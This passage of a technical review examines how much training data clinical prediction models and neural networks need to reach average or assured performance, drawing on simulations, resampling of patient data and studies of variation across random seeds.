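| Total cases | Best possible R² of 0.32 | Best possible R² of 0.10 | Best possible R² of 0.05 |
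|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% | 17% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 18% | 21% |
| 20,000 | 59% | 41% | 23% |
| 25,000 | 71% | 64% | 17% |
| 35,000 | 80% | 74% | 15% |
| 50,000 | 91% | 84% | 15% |

Cheng and colleagues did not calculate sample sizes for the mean criterion, but the table allows an estimate. The median network matches the linear model when half of the networks beat it. In the first condition, half beat it at about 12,000 cases and 80% at 35,000, a ratio of about 3. In the second, the sizes are about 22,000 and 43,000, a ratio of about 2. Both ratios are higher than the 1.1 to 1.4 that Olaniran and colleagues found for the AUC and R² of regressions, which would support the stronger reading of the claim.

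But the scores contain a lot of noise because the test sets made up only a fifth of each dataset. With 10,000 cases in the first condition, each network's score came from 2,000 people. By the usual formula for the sampling error of R², a test set of that size would by itself produce at least as much scatter as Cheng and colleagues report. This noise hardly affects the sample size at which half of the networks succeed, but it increases the sample size at which 80% do. The ratios for true performance are therefore probably lower than 3 and 2, but the published results do not show by how much.

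The target also makes these ratios hard to compare with those for regressions. The target was to outperform a linear model. In some conditions that model's R² was already close to the best possible, so the target lay on a flat part of the learning curve, which raises the ratio.

In the third condition, more data made the network less likely to outperform the linear model. The predictors explain so little that the typical network never performs as well as the linear model. With 1,000 cases, 40% of the networks still scored higher, mostly by luck, which larger samples removed. A developer who tested one network on a small dataset could easily have concluded that it was the better model.

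*Evaluating The Predictive Reliability of Neural Networks in Psychological Research* describes a more extreme case, in which researchers trained networks on data with no relationship between the predictors and the outcome. With a yes-or-no outcome and fewer than 100 or 200 people in the sample, some networks appeared to predict the outcome on separate test data. The experiment measures the risk of a false discovery, so it doesn't give the sample size needed for either average or assured performance.

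### The three case studies

Shamsutdinova and colleagues illustrated their review with three clinical prediction problems from earlier research. For each one, they collected 23 sample size estimates from software, formulas and published results. Two of the packages gave estimates for a calibration slope of 0.9 with assurance:

| Case | Prevalence | Predictors | AUC | pmsims | samplesizedev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
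| 1 | 6.3% | 10 | 0.82 | 3,510 | 940 |
| 2 | 11% | 44 | 0.86 | 4,198 | 5,047 |
| 3 | 25% | 17 | 0.80 | 1,439 | 1,857 |

In the first case, the two estimates differ by a factor of almost four, although Shamsutdinova and colleagues describe the two sets as comparable. The lower estimate is hard to believe because Olaniran and colleagues needed 1,641 cases to meet the mean criterion alone in a similar setting, with 10 predictors, a prevalence of 5% and an AUC of 0.80.

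Across all the methods, the estimates for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000 in the first case and from 1,000 to 15,000 in the other two. They exceeded 20,000 when the regression had the wrong form for the population. Estimates for machine learning models ranged from 2,000 to tens of thousands, and the five- to tenfold figure comes from these.

This finding provides little evidence about assured performance, because only pmsims and samplesizedev supplied assurance-based estimates, apparently all for logistic regression. The machine learning figures, which pool neural networks with random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, therefore concern average performance. If a network needed ten times as much data as a regression under both criteria, it would fit the finding, but its assurance ratio would be no higher than the regression's.

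The finding is consistent with the weaker claim that unstable models need more data, but it does not show that instability is the cause. A flexible model also has to learn the shape of each relationship from the data. If the relationships are linear, a regression that already assumes linearity does not need data for this.

### What simulation cannot show

A simulated sample size is correct only for the population the researcher specified. According to Pavlou and colleagues, however, the distribution of the predictors has little effect on sample sizes for the calibration slope, provided that the prevalence and the C-statistic are specified correctly. The distribution matters more if the aim is to limit the uncertainty in each person's estimated risk.

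Researchers have to guess the C-statistic before they collect the data. For 10 predictors and a prevalence of 10%, the corrected formula gives 2,070 cases if the C-statistic is 0.70 and 1,350 if it is 0.75. An error of 0.05 in that guess can therefore change the sample size by more than the choice between the mean and assurance criteria does for an AUC target.

Olaniran and colleagues also warn that their search for a starting range may fail if performance gets worse as n grows, which can happen near the peak of double descent.

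The direct test of the stronger reading would run the same search twice for a neural network, once under each criterion, and then do the same for a regression with the same target in the same population. Neither Olaniran and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues did this. One obstacle is the computing required. Cheng and colleagues compared 81 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the step size, and trained 10 networks for each, so one repetition took 810 training runs. A search with 1,000 repetitions would take 810,000. Cheng and colleagues' simulation ran for five days on a powerful server, with networks of at most 30 hidden units.

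The other obstacle is the simulated data. Developers use deep networks mainly for images, text and other inputs whose structure nobody can write down as a formula. A population of independent, normally distributed predictors has none of that structure, so a network's flexibility does little to improve its predictions there but still adds its full variance. Measuring the assurance ratio where networks are useful requires samples from real data.

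## Resampling studies on real patient data

A database of several hundred thousand patients can stand in for the population. Researchers draw many small training samples from it, fit a model to each, and compare these models with one fitted to the whole database. The link between predictors and outcomes then comes from patient records instead of an invented formula.

### Average performance of four methods

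Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, took this approach with 16 datasets of 70,000 to 1,000,000 records, each with a yes-or-no health outcome. Eight of the datasets were artificially enlarged from smaller real ones. They compared logistic regression with three more flexible methods. Random forests average many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. XGBoost grows trees in sequence, so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The neural networks had one hidden layer of 20 units and trained for 10 passes through the data.

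At each sample size, Silvey and Liu drew 10 random samples, estimated the AUC in each by cross-validation and averaged the results. They fitted a smooth learning curve to these averages and found the sample size at which the curve came within 0.02 of the AUC that the same method reached on the full dataset.

| Method | Median sample size | Range across datasets | Average events per predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
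| Logistic regression | 696 | 204–6,798 | 11 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 250–140,499 | 231 |
| XGBoost | 9,960 | 960–65,556 | 205 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 1,824–180,835 | 342 |

The last column counts patients with the rarer outcome. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg found a similar pattern in 2014. Silvey and Liu report that this earlier study used a stricter margin of 0.01, and that random forests and neural networks needed more than 200 events per predictor, far more than logistic regression.

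Because Silvey and Liu averaged the 10 results, their sample sizes meet a mean criterion. They do not report how much the AUC varied among the 10 samples, so an assurance ratio cannot be calculated from their figures. The wide ranges in the table show how much the required sample size differs between medical problems, not between samples of the same patients.

The methods also had different targets. On a dataset called Cholesterol, the network's target was an AUC of 0.694, which was 0.02 below what it reached with all the data. Logistic regression reached only 0.669 with all the data, so its target was 0.649. The network needed 180,835 cases to reach its target and the regression needed 1,368 to reach its own, but no amount of data would have brought the regression up to the network's target. The regression could not have reached the network's target on five other datasets either. On these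 six datasets, the network needed 16 to 132 times as much data as the regression.

Different targets explain at most part of the gap, however. On six other datasets, the two methods' full-data AUCs were within 0.01 of each other, but the network still needed about 4 to 11 times as much data. In one heart disease dataset, the network had a lower target than the regression (0.781 against 0.789) but needed 25,120 cases, compared with about 6,800 for the regression. This is good evidence for the weaker reading of the claim about neural networks, that they need more data than a regression to perform equally well on average.

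It is less clear that instability is the reason. The network needed about 10 times as many cases on the three datasets where XGBoost beat logistic regression by at least 0.05, which suggests that it uses much of the extra data to learn complicated relationships. Some of its slow improvement may also reflect too little training, because ten passes through 500 cases give a network about a hundredth as many weight updates as ten passes through 50,000. Shamsutdinova and colleagues used Silvey and Liu's calculator for some of their machine learning estimates, so their five- to tenfold figure rests partly on the same evidence.

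### Assured performance on real data

Pate and colleagues published the variation between samples for a Cox regression with 13 coefficients. They scored all 1,000 models at each sample size on the same 100,000 women. Models developed on 1,434 women had a median C-statistic of 0.857 and a 25th percentile of 0.852. With 2,954 women, the 25th percentile was 0.861. Interpolation suggests that it would reach 0.857 at about 2,000 to 2,150 women. Raising the chance of a C-statistic of at least 0.857 from 50% to 75% would therefore take 1.4 to 1.5 times as much data, which is a rough assurance ratio. The same calculation for men gives a ratio of about 1.3, as does the large-sample theory for a model of this size.

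The closest equivalent for machine learning covers ensembles of decision trees but not neural networks. In *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a calculator that gives the sample size needed to reach a target AUC with a chosen probability. They used 13 health datasets, each with about 250,000 to 4.7 million records. For each dataset and method, they trained up to 2,300 models on samples of different sizes and recorded which reached the target. They then trained another model to predict the probability of reaching the target from the sample size and three features of the data: the balance between the two outcomes, the number of predictor parameters, and how evenly patients are spread across each predictor's values.

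The target is loose. In the version that works best, a model succeeds if it reaches 85% of the AUC that its method achieves on the full dataset. If the full-dataset AUC is 0.80, the target is 0.68, which is only 60% of the improvement over chance. If the full-dataset AUC is 0.58, the target is 0.493, so a model could succeed while ranking patients slightly worse than chance.

At such a target, greater certainty requires little additional data. Mitsakakis and colleagues report how far a regression formula overshot the required sample size at 80% and at 90% certainty. The formula gives the same sample size in both cases, so any change in the overshoot comes from the required size. The typical change was about 4% for random forests and close to zero for the two boosted-tree methods. These models were still on the steep part of the learning curve.

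The calculator's predictions were often far off. When Mitsakakis and colleagues tested it on datasets they had left out of its training, its typical error for one boosted-tree method was a factor of about three. For a Canadian health survey, it recommended 855 cases when 100 were enough.

Mitsakakis and colleagues also conclude that the pmsampsize formulas greatly overestimate the data that machine learning needs. For a COVID-19 dataset, the formulas gave a required sample size of 19,168 cases, while 670 were enough to reach the target of 85% of the best AUC. But the formulas are designed to limit overfitting, with an expected calibration slope of 0.9, and a model can reach the AUC target with badly miscalibrated risks. The comparison therefore does not show that 670 cases would give reliable risk estimates.

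Another of their criticisms is probably based on a mistake. They report that formulas from an earlier study, apparently Silvey and Liu's, gave sample sizes as large as 10⁵² cases for a random forest. As published, Silvey and Liu's formula for random forests cannot give a sample size above about 330,000. It multiplies the sample size by 12.3 if the data are highly nonlinear and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Numbers like 10⁵² would result from applying that multiplier once for every 0.01 difference in AUC between the random forest and logistic regression.

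### Checking stability with the bootstrap

Most developers have one dataset of modest size and cannot draw fresh samples from millions of records. Riley and Collins recommend that they imitate fresh samples with the bootstrap:

1. Fit the model to all N patients and record each patient's estimated risk.
2. Draw N patients from the same dataset at random, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
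3. Build a new model on this bootstrap sample, repeating every step of the original procedure, including any tuning and selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.
6. Plot each patient's bootstrap estimates against the original estimate, and calculate the average absolute difference between them.

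The result is a prediction instability plot. Points close to the diagonal mean that each patient's predicted risk changes little with the training sample, while a wide band means that it depends heavily on which other patients were included.

In a simulation with samples of 100 people, one person with a true risk near 0.5 received estimates from 0.14 to 0.85. Riley and Collins repeated it with 385 people, the minimum under the usual formulas. Calibration across the population became fairly stable, but individual estimates still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, the same person's estimates could be off by about 0.1.

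They then applied the bootstrap check to GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 7% died within 30 days. All the models in this table use the same seven predictors:

| Model | Patients | Average difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 | 0.3 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 3.0 |
| Penalised logistic regression | 752 | 1.9 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 752 | 1.9 |
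| Random forest, default settings | 752 | 4.7 |

For patients whose original estimate was 10%, the random forest with default settings gave bootstrap estimates from 0 to 50%. Limiting the depth of the trees made it as stable as the penalised regression. When Riley and Collins held back 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the shallow forest, the average difference rose from 1.9 to 4.5 points, mainly because fewer patients were left to train it. Stability therefore depends on the settings and how the data are used, as well as on the type of model.

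The check measures how much estimates vary around the original model, not how far they are from the truth. Kim and Barber's limit on black-box stability tests also applies to it.

### Why a reliable AUC can hide unreliable risks

Pate and colleagues measured both kinds of variation on the same models. The third column of this table gives the typical distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimates for a woman whose risk was 9–10% according to the model fitted to the whole population. The last column gives the chance that a woman with a risk of 14–15% would get an estimate below 10%, the British threshold for statins.

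| Women per sample | Middle 95% of C-statistics | Spread in one woman's risk, percentage points | Chance of falling below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 0.802–0.864 | 14.4 | 27% |
| 2,954 | 0.856–0.867 | 9.6 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.865–0.868 | 5.2 | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.867–0.868 | 2.3 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.868–0.868 | 1.6 | under 0.01% |

The C-statistic hardly changes from 10,000 women upwards, but the spread in individual risks continues to shrink roughly as 1/√n. At 10,000 women, selecting the third of models with the highest C-statistics only reduced the typical spread from 5.2 points to 4.3.

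In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) found a more extreme contrast using 500 of the GUSTO-I patients. 95% of the bootstrap models had C-statistics between 0.77 and 0.82, but their estimates for a patient whose original estimate was 20% ranged from about 0% to 80%.

One reason is that a single patient has little influence on the C-statistic. Of the 500 patients, 35 died and 465 survived, so each survivor appears in only 1 of every 465 pairs used to calculate it. Moving one survivor from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the C-statistic by at most 0.002.

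Changes in many patients' estimated risks can lower the C-statistic, but may lower it by the same amount for every training sample. Suppose the true log-odds are normally distributed with equal spread among patients with and without the outcome, and the best possible C-statistic is 0.80. A flexible model adds an independent error, with a standard deviation of 0.6, to each patient's log-odds. A patient with a true risk of 20% would then receive estimates between about 7% and 45% in 95% of refits. Yet in a large population every refitted model would have a C-statistic of about 0.77, because the errors would disrupt the ranking of patients to the same extent each time.

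In this example, instability lowers the average AUC but adds almost nothing to its spread, so the assurance ratio for a target of 0.79 would be close to 1. Real errors are partly shared, because similar patients tend to receive similar errors, and the shared part makes the AUC vary between samples.

### Effective sample size

Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, express a patient's uncertainty as a number of people. If p is the patient's risk and Var(p̂) is the variance of the estimate across refitted models, the effective sample size is:

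N* = p(1 − p) / Var(p̂)

For example, if a patient's risk is 10% and the estimates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, N* is 0.09/0.0001, or 900. The estimate is as precise as the death rate observed among 900 patients with the same characteristics.

They fitted five types of model to the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I. To estimate the variance, they simulated new outcomes from each fitted model and refitted it 200 times. In their tests, this method was more accurate than ordinary bootstrapping, which underestimated N* for neural networks and greatly overestimated it for random forests. The last column below shows the median N* converted into a standard deviation for a patient with a 10% risk.

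| Model | Median N* | Range of N* | Standard deviation at 10% risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12–63,125 | 0.6 |
| Elastic net (penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59–6,299 | 0.7 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3–2,595 | 1.6 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2–942 | 2.2 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1–1,643 | 15 |

In 17,796 patients from other countries, all five models had C-statistics of 0.82 or 0.83 and calibration slopes between 0.96 and 1.04. A developer would have had little reason to prefer one model to another on these standard measures. But if the variance of a patient's estimate is inversely proportional to the sample size, the neural network would need about 13 times as much data as the logistic regression to give the typical patient an equally stable estimate.

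This is the most direct evidence from patient data that a neural network's predictions are less stable than a regression's. It does not show that the network's performance is less reliable, because Thomassen and colleagues tested only one fitted model of each type on the foreign patients and did not measure how much the C-statistic varied between refits. Some of the network's variance may come from its random initial weights rather than the training sample.

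A high N* does not guarantee accuracy either. Logistic regression gets much of its stability from assuming a particular formula, and its estimates for patients who don't fit that formula can be stable but wrong. For some patients at very low risk, the N* for logistic regression exceeded the total number of patients in the data.

### Planning for precise individual risks

A developer who wants stable estimates for individuals can plan for them directly, using the method Riley and colleagues applied to acute kidney injury. Their other example is a logistic regression that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no variables: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation.

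The usual formulas require 453 people for this model, which has only three predictors. At that size, the average 95% uncertainty interval would be 8 percentage points wide, but people with a risk of 49% would have an interval from 28% to 70%. To make every interval at most 10 points wide, the developers would need 9,126 people, about 20 times as many. This ratio is far larger than any assurance ratio reported so far for the AUC or the calibration slope.

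Such precision may be unnecessary. If doctors offer preventive treatment to everyone with a risk above 6%, they will treat a patient the same way whether the risk is 28% or 70%, and Riley and colleagues consider 453 people adequate. If the threshold were 20%, they would recommend about 1,224 people, to narrow the interval for those whose risk is 13%. The right sample size therefore depends on which patients have risks close to a decision threshold.

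### Sample sizes in published studies

*Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 119 logistic regression models published in July 2020. Only nine of the studies justified their sample size. The reviewers could calculate the minimum sample size under the pmsampsize formulas for 94 studies, and 73% of these fell short of it. The median C-statistic was 0.83 in the studies that were too small and 0.84 in the others, so readers could not have identified the undersized studies from this measure.

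Results are similar for machine learning. *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 cancer studies published in December 2022, most of which used random forests. Only one of the studies justified its sample size. Of the 17 that reported enough detail to calculate a minimum sample size, only five met the minimum for a regression, and the median shortfall was 302 patients with the outcome.

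Tsegaye and colleagues treat the minimum sample size for regression as a lower bound for machine learning, arguing that more flexible models almost certainly need more data. Pavlou and colleagues also warn that calculations for regression do not apply to methods such as random forests, which may need substantially larger samples. Mitsakakis and colleagues reject the lower bound, but their much smaller sample sizes are for a much easier target. For developers who want well-calibrated risks, the regression minimum remains a sensible starting point, although it targets only average performance.

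## What repeated training of neural networks shows

Thomassen and colleagues found that a neural network's risk estimates for individual patients varied far more between refits than a logistic regression's, but they did not measure how much its overall performance varied. Researchers can measure both kinds of variation by training the same network many times. Most of these experiments reuse one training set and change only the random seed, so they leave out the variation from drawing a different training sample, which an assurance criterion also has to cover.

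### One changed weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 14-layer image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They varied one source of randomness at a time, such as the initial weights or the order of the data, and trained 100 networks for each source. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images, whichever source varied.

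They then fixed every random choice and changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount that the computer could represent, typically less than a billionth. In one comparison, the altered and unaltered networks differed in accuracy by 10 percentage points after three passes through the data. By the end of training both were about 90% accurate, but across 100 such networks, pairs still disagreed on 10.6% of the images. The results were similar for most other networks:

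| Network and data | Standard deviation of test accuracy, points | Disagreement, all random choices varied | Disagreement, one weight changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Small network, MNIST digits | 0.05 | 0.56% | 0.30% |
| 18 layers, ImageNet | 0.10 | 20.7% | 20.6% |

The second column also covers networks trained with different random choices throughout. Two such networks classified a fifth of the images differently on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but had nearly the same accuracy.

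When Summers and Dinneen changed one initial weight of a linear classifier, none of its test predictions changed. Adding a single hidden layer made its predictions unstable.

Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (2023) confirmed the result by multiplying one random weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, while networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. In short training runs, changing the one weight had less effect than changing the seed.

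Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, examined how networks' weights diverge. They made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and trained both with identical random choices. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises along this line, the copies have ended in separate valleys of the loss. Altering one weight at the start of training reliably led to separate valleys, but small changes made after the first 0.5% of training had much less effect.

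Kwok and colleagues tested whether the copies were the same network with its units in a different order, but the best reordering they found did not lower the loss between the copies. The copies had therefore probably learned different functions. Using wider, shallower networks or raising the step size more gradually at the start of training reduced the sensitivity but did not eliminate it. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, although stability bounds for gradient descent allow such growth.

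A tiny change early in training therefore alters both the weights and the predictions. Performance also varies if the changed predictions alter the total error.

### Test scores and true accuracy

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Test accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap that computer vision researchers would usually consider a significant improvement. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. But every network was scored on the same test images, so the best one might only have scored highest by chance on those images.

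Jordan tested this explanation by training a nine-layer network 60,000 times at each of four training lengths:

| Passes through the data | Standard deviation of test accuracy, points | Best run minus worst run, points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

The networks with zero passes were untrained and could only guess. After 64 passes, average accuracy was 94.42%.

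Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produce better networks, a network that does well on the first half should also do well on the second. This was true after short training, but after 64 passes the relationship had almost disappeared. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average.

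A simple model explains this result. For each test image i, let εᵢ be the share of networks that misclassify it. Suppose that a network's error on one image does not change its chance of an error on any other. Its score is then like the result of n tosses of differently weighted coins, and the variance of the test error is:

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

After 64 passes, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs, only five differed from the prediction by more than two points.

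If some networks are truly better than others, their errors are not independent, and test scores vary more than the formula predicts. Jordan proved that the excess gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error:

estimated variance of true error = n/(n − 1) × [variance of test error − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

After four training passes, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.56 points, whereas independent errors would produce only 0.22. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was therefore 0.52 points, so some seeds produced better networks than others. After 64 passes, the estimate was only 0.033 points, which means the networks misclassified different images but nearly the same number of them. The variance of true accuracy was then about a twentieth of the variance on the test set.

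Such a small spread hardly affects the required sample size. When Jordan removed 80% of the training images, average accuracy fell to 87.5%. Training on the full dataset, which had five times as many images, had therefore reduced the error by a factor of about √5. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about 1% more images would raise the chance of reaching 94.42% accuracy from about 50% to 80%. The assurance ratio for seeds alone is then about 1.01, compared with 1.04 for excess loss in a correctly specified regression with 1,000 parameters. Variation between training samples could make the network's ratio higher.

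Jordan also showed how to predict the noise without training thousands of networks. Among the images that 30% to 40% of networks label "cat", about 30% to 40% really are cats. If this agreement holds exactly in a two-class problem, and true accuracy hardly varies, the variance of the test error is the average error divided by twice the number of test examples. Across 511 two-class problems made by grouping the CIFAR-10 classes, this formula fitted the observed values with an R² of 0.996. By the same formula, a two-class network with a 10% error rate on a test set of 2,000 patients would have a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.5 percentage points between seeds, even if every version were equally good.

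The results depend on the training settings as well as the length of training. When Jordan doubled the step size from its best value, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose fivefold. A developer who looked only at test scores could easily miss this change.

### Unfamiliar and altered inputs

Networks that perform equally well on familiar images can differ more on others. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five kinds of test data:

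| Test data | Standard deviation of true accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, images unlike the training data | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketches | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

Accuracy on sketches varies enough that a group of 50 networks contains, on average, a pair that differ by more than one percentage point. Networks that did well on ImageNet-Sketch also tended to do better on ImageNet-R, but not on ObjectNet. A developer therefore can't pick a seed that is good for unfamiliar data in general. An assurance calculation for one population may also be too optimistic for another, such as patients at a hospital that did not contribute training data.

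The spread can be far larger when the measure is resistance to small changes in the input. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST digits. For each of 100 test images, they ran software that tries to prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel can alter the network's answer. Certified robustness is the percentage of images for which the proof succeeds.

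| Largest pixel change, ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation between seeds, points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. The differences in robustness are real, however. The choice of 100 images can account for a standard deviation of at most about 5 points, and the networks' results on the first 50 images correlated at 0.966 or higher with their results on the other 50.

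The spread is large partly because certified robustness falls sharply as ε increases. Average robustness drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in ε, so small differences in the pixel changes that networks can withstand produce large differences in the percentage certified. The software also had a five-minute limit per image, so part of the spread may reflect how difficult each network was to analyse.

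When Le and Cao repeated the experiment with images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on ε. The correlation between the two halves of the test images was as low as 0.311. At most values of ε, the standard deviation was not much larger than the 4 to 5 points that the choice of images could produce. Unlike on MNIST, much of the apparent difference between seeds may therefore be test-set noise.

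### Language models trained from scratch

Language models show a similar contrast between steady accuracy and changing answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every model learned from the same English documents, but their order and the model's initial weights varied.

At each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but the individual answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Kappa had peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, before the models reached their final accuracy.

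Two runs, both at the largest size, were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. If these two missed a target that the other eight met, the observed success rate would be 80%. But ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, because the 95% confidence interval for two failures is about 3% to 56%.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used these models to track how predictions diverge during training. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers compared these probabilities across five seeds at each model size.

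For the first 16 steps, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability. By step 256, they had learned how common each token is, and their predictions became very similar. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000 as they began to use the preceding words. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. The models' average loss fell throughout, even while their predictions were diverging.

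Larger models were more stable in their typical predictions, although the only outlying runs occurred at the largest size. The remaining differences were greatest for rare tokens and for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the trained models differed from one another more than the untrained ones did. A model can therefore have a small average loss and still make unstable predictions for uncommon inputs, much as a clinical model can have a steady C-statistic and still give unstable risk estimates for individual patients.

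Small differences in loss can also correspond to large differences in the amount of training data. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) studied a technique that briefly trains a model on an artificial language of matching brackets before training it on ordinary text. Earlier research had found that the technique reduced the ordinary text needed to reach a given loss by 33%. Riazhskykh and colleagues tested their smallest models in 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenization method, with three seeds for each.

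The technique reduced the amount of data needed with all three seeds in 20 combinations and increased it with all three in six. The results were mixed in the other 22. Late in training, the learning curve is so flat that a small difference in loss between two models can correspond to a large number of training tokens.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* that synthetic pre-pretraining still helped models of up to 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, it saved at least 21 billion tokens. They repeated only one comparison at that size with three seeds, and every other result came from a single run.

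### Fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model that has already learned from a large dataset, which means training it further on a smaller one. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The training set, MRPC, has 3,668 sentence pairs, and Jordan trained each version with 1,000 seeds.

The smaller version had a standard deviation of 0.80 points in test accuracy, but only 0.21 in true accuracy. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation in its test accuracy came from differences in true accuracy. Training the larger version several times and keeping the run that does best on validation data can therefore produce a better model. This is of little use for the smaller version, whose top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

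In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found even larger differences between tasks. They fine-tuned another language model, RoBERTa-large, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.07 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions have the same meaning, and 18.22 points on one version of RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another. Zhou and colleagues call these figures variances, but their formula gives standard deviations.

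The small evaluation set explains very little of the variation on RTE. With 500 examples and an average accuracy of 69.6%, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, which would account for around 1% of the observed variance.

The amount of training data does not fully explain the differences in standard deviation between tasks either. QQP has about 364,000 training examples and this version of RTE only 2,500, but a second version of RTE that Zhou and colleagues used, with 2,490 examples and half the step size, had a standard deviation of only 0.47 points. On MultiRC, which asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct, the standard deviation was 12.21 points despite more than 27,000 training examples. Across all the tasks, the correlation between training size and standard deviation was only −0.25.

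Judging by the averages, some runs seem to have failed completely. The MultiRC figures are close to what four runs with an accuracy of about 84% and one of about 57% would produce. Recall, the share of correct answers that a model accepts, had a standard deviation of 38 points, as it would if one model rejected every answer. The figures for the unstable version of RTE are consistent with three runs at about 83% and two near 50%, which is chance level for a yes-or-no question. If so, no RTE run was close to the average of 69.6%.

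More pre-training does not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT taken from three points in its pre-training. On RTE and a question-answering task, the version with the most pre-training was the most sensitive to small changes in its weights. They found a similar pattern in a larger language model fine-tuned on mathematical problems, but in image classifiers, longer pre-training increased stability.

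### Runs that either succeed or fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds at each model size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As model size increased, the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy rose gradually in most cases, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

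In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of relevant data. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter language model with random values. They then trained the model on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and repeated this with 80 seeds.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into one group that still failed and another that scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, none failed. Models three times as large had no failures at 10%. The split at 10% also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so it was not just a result of marking each answer as right or wrong.

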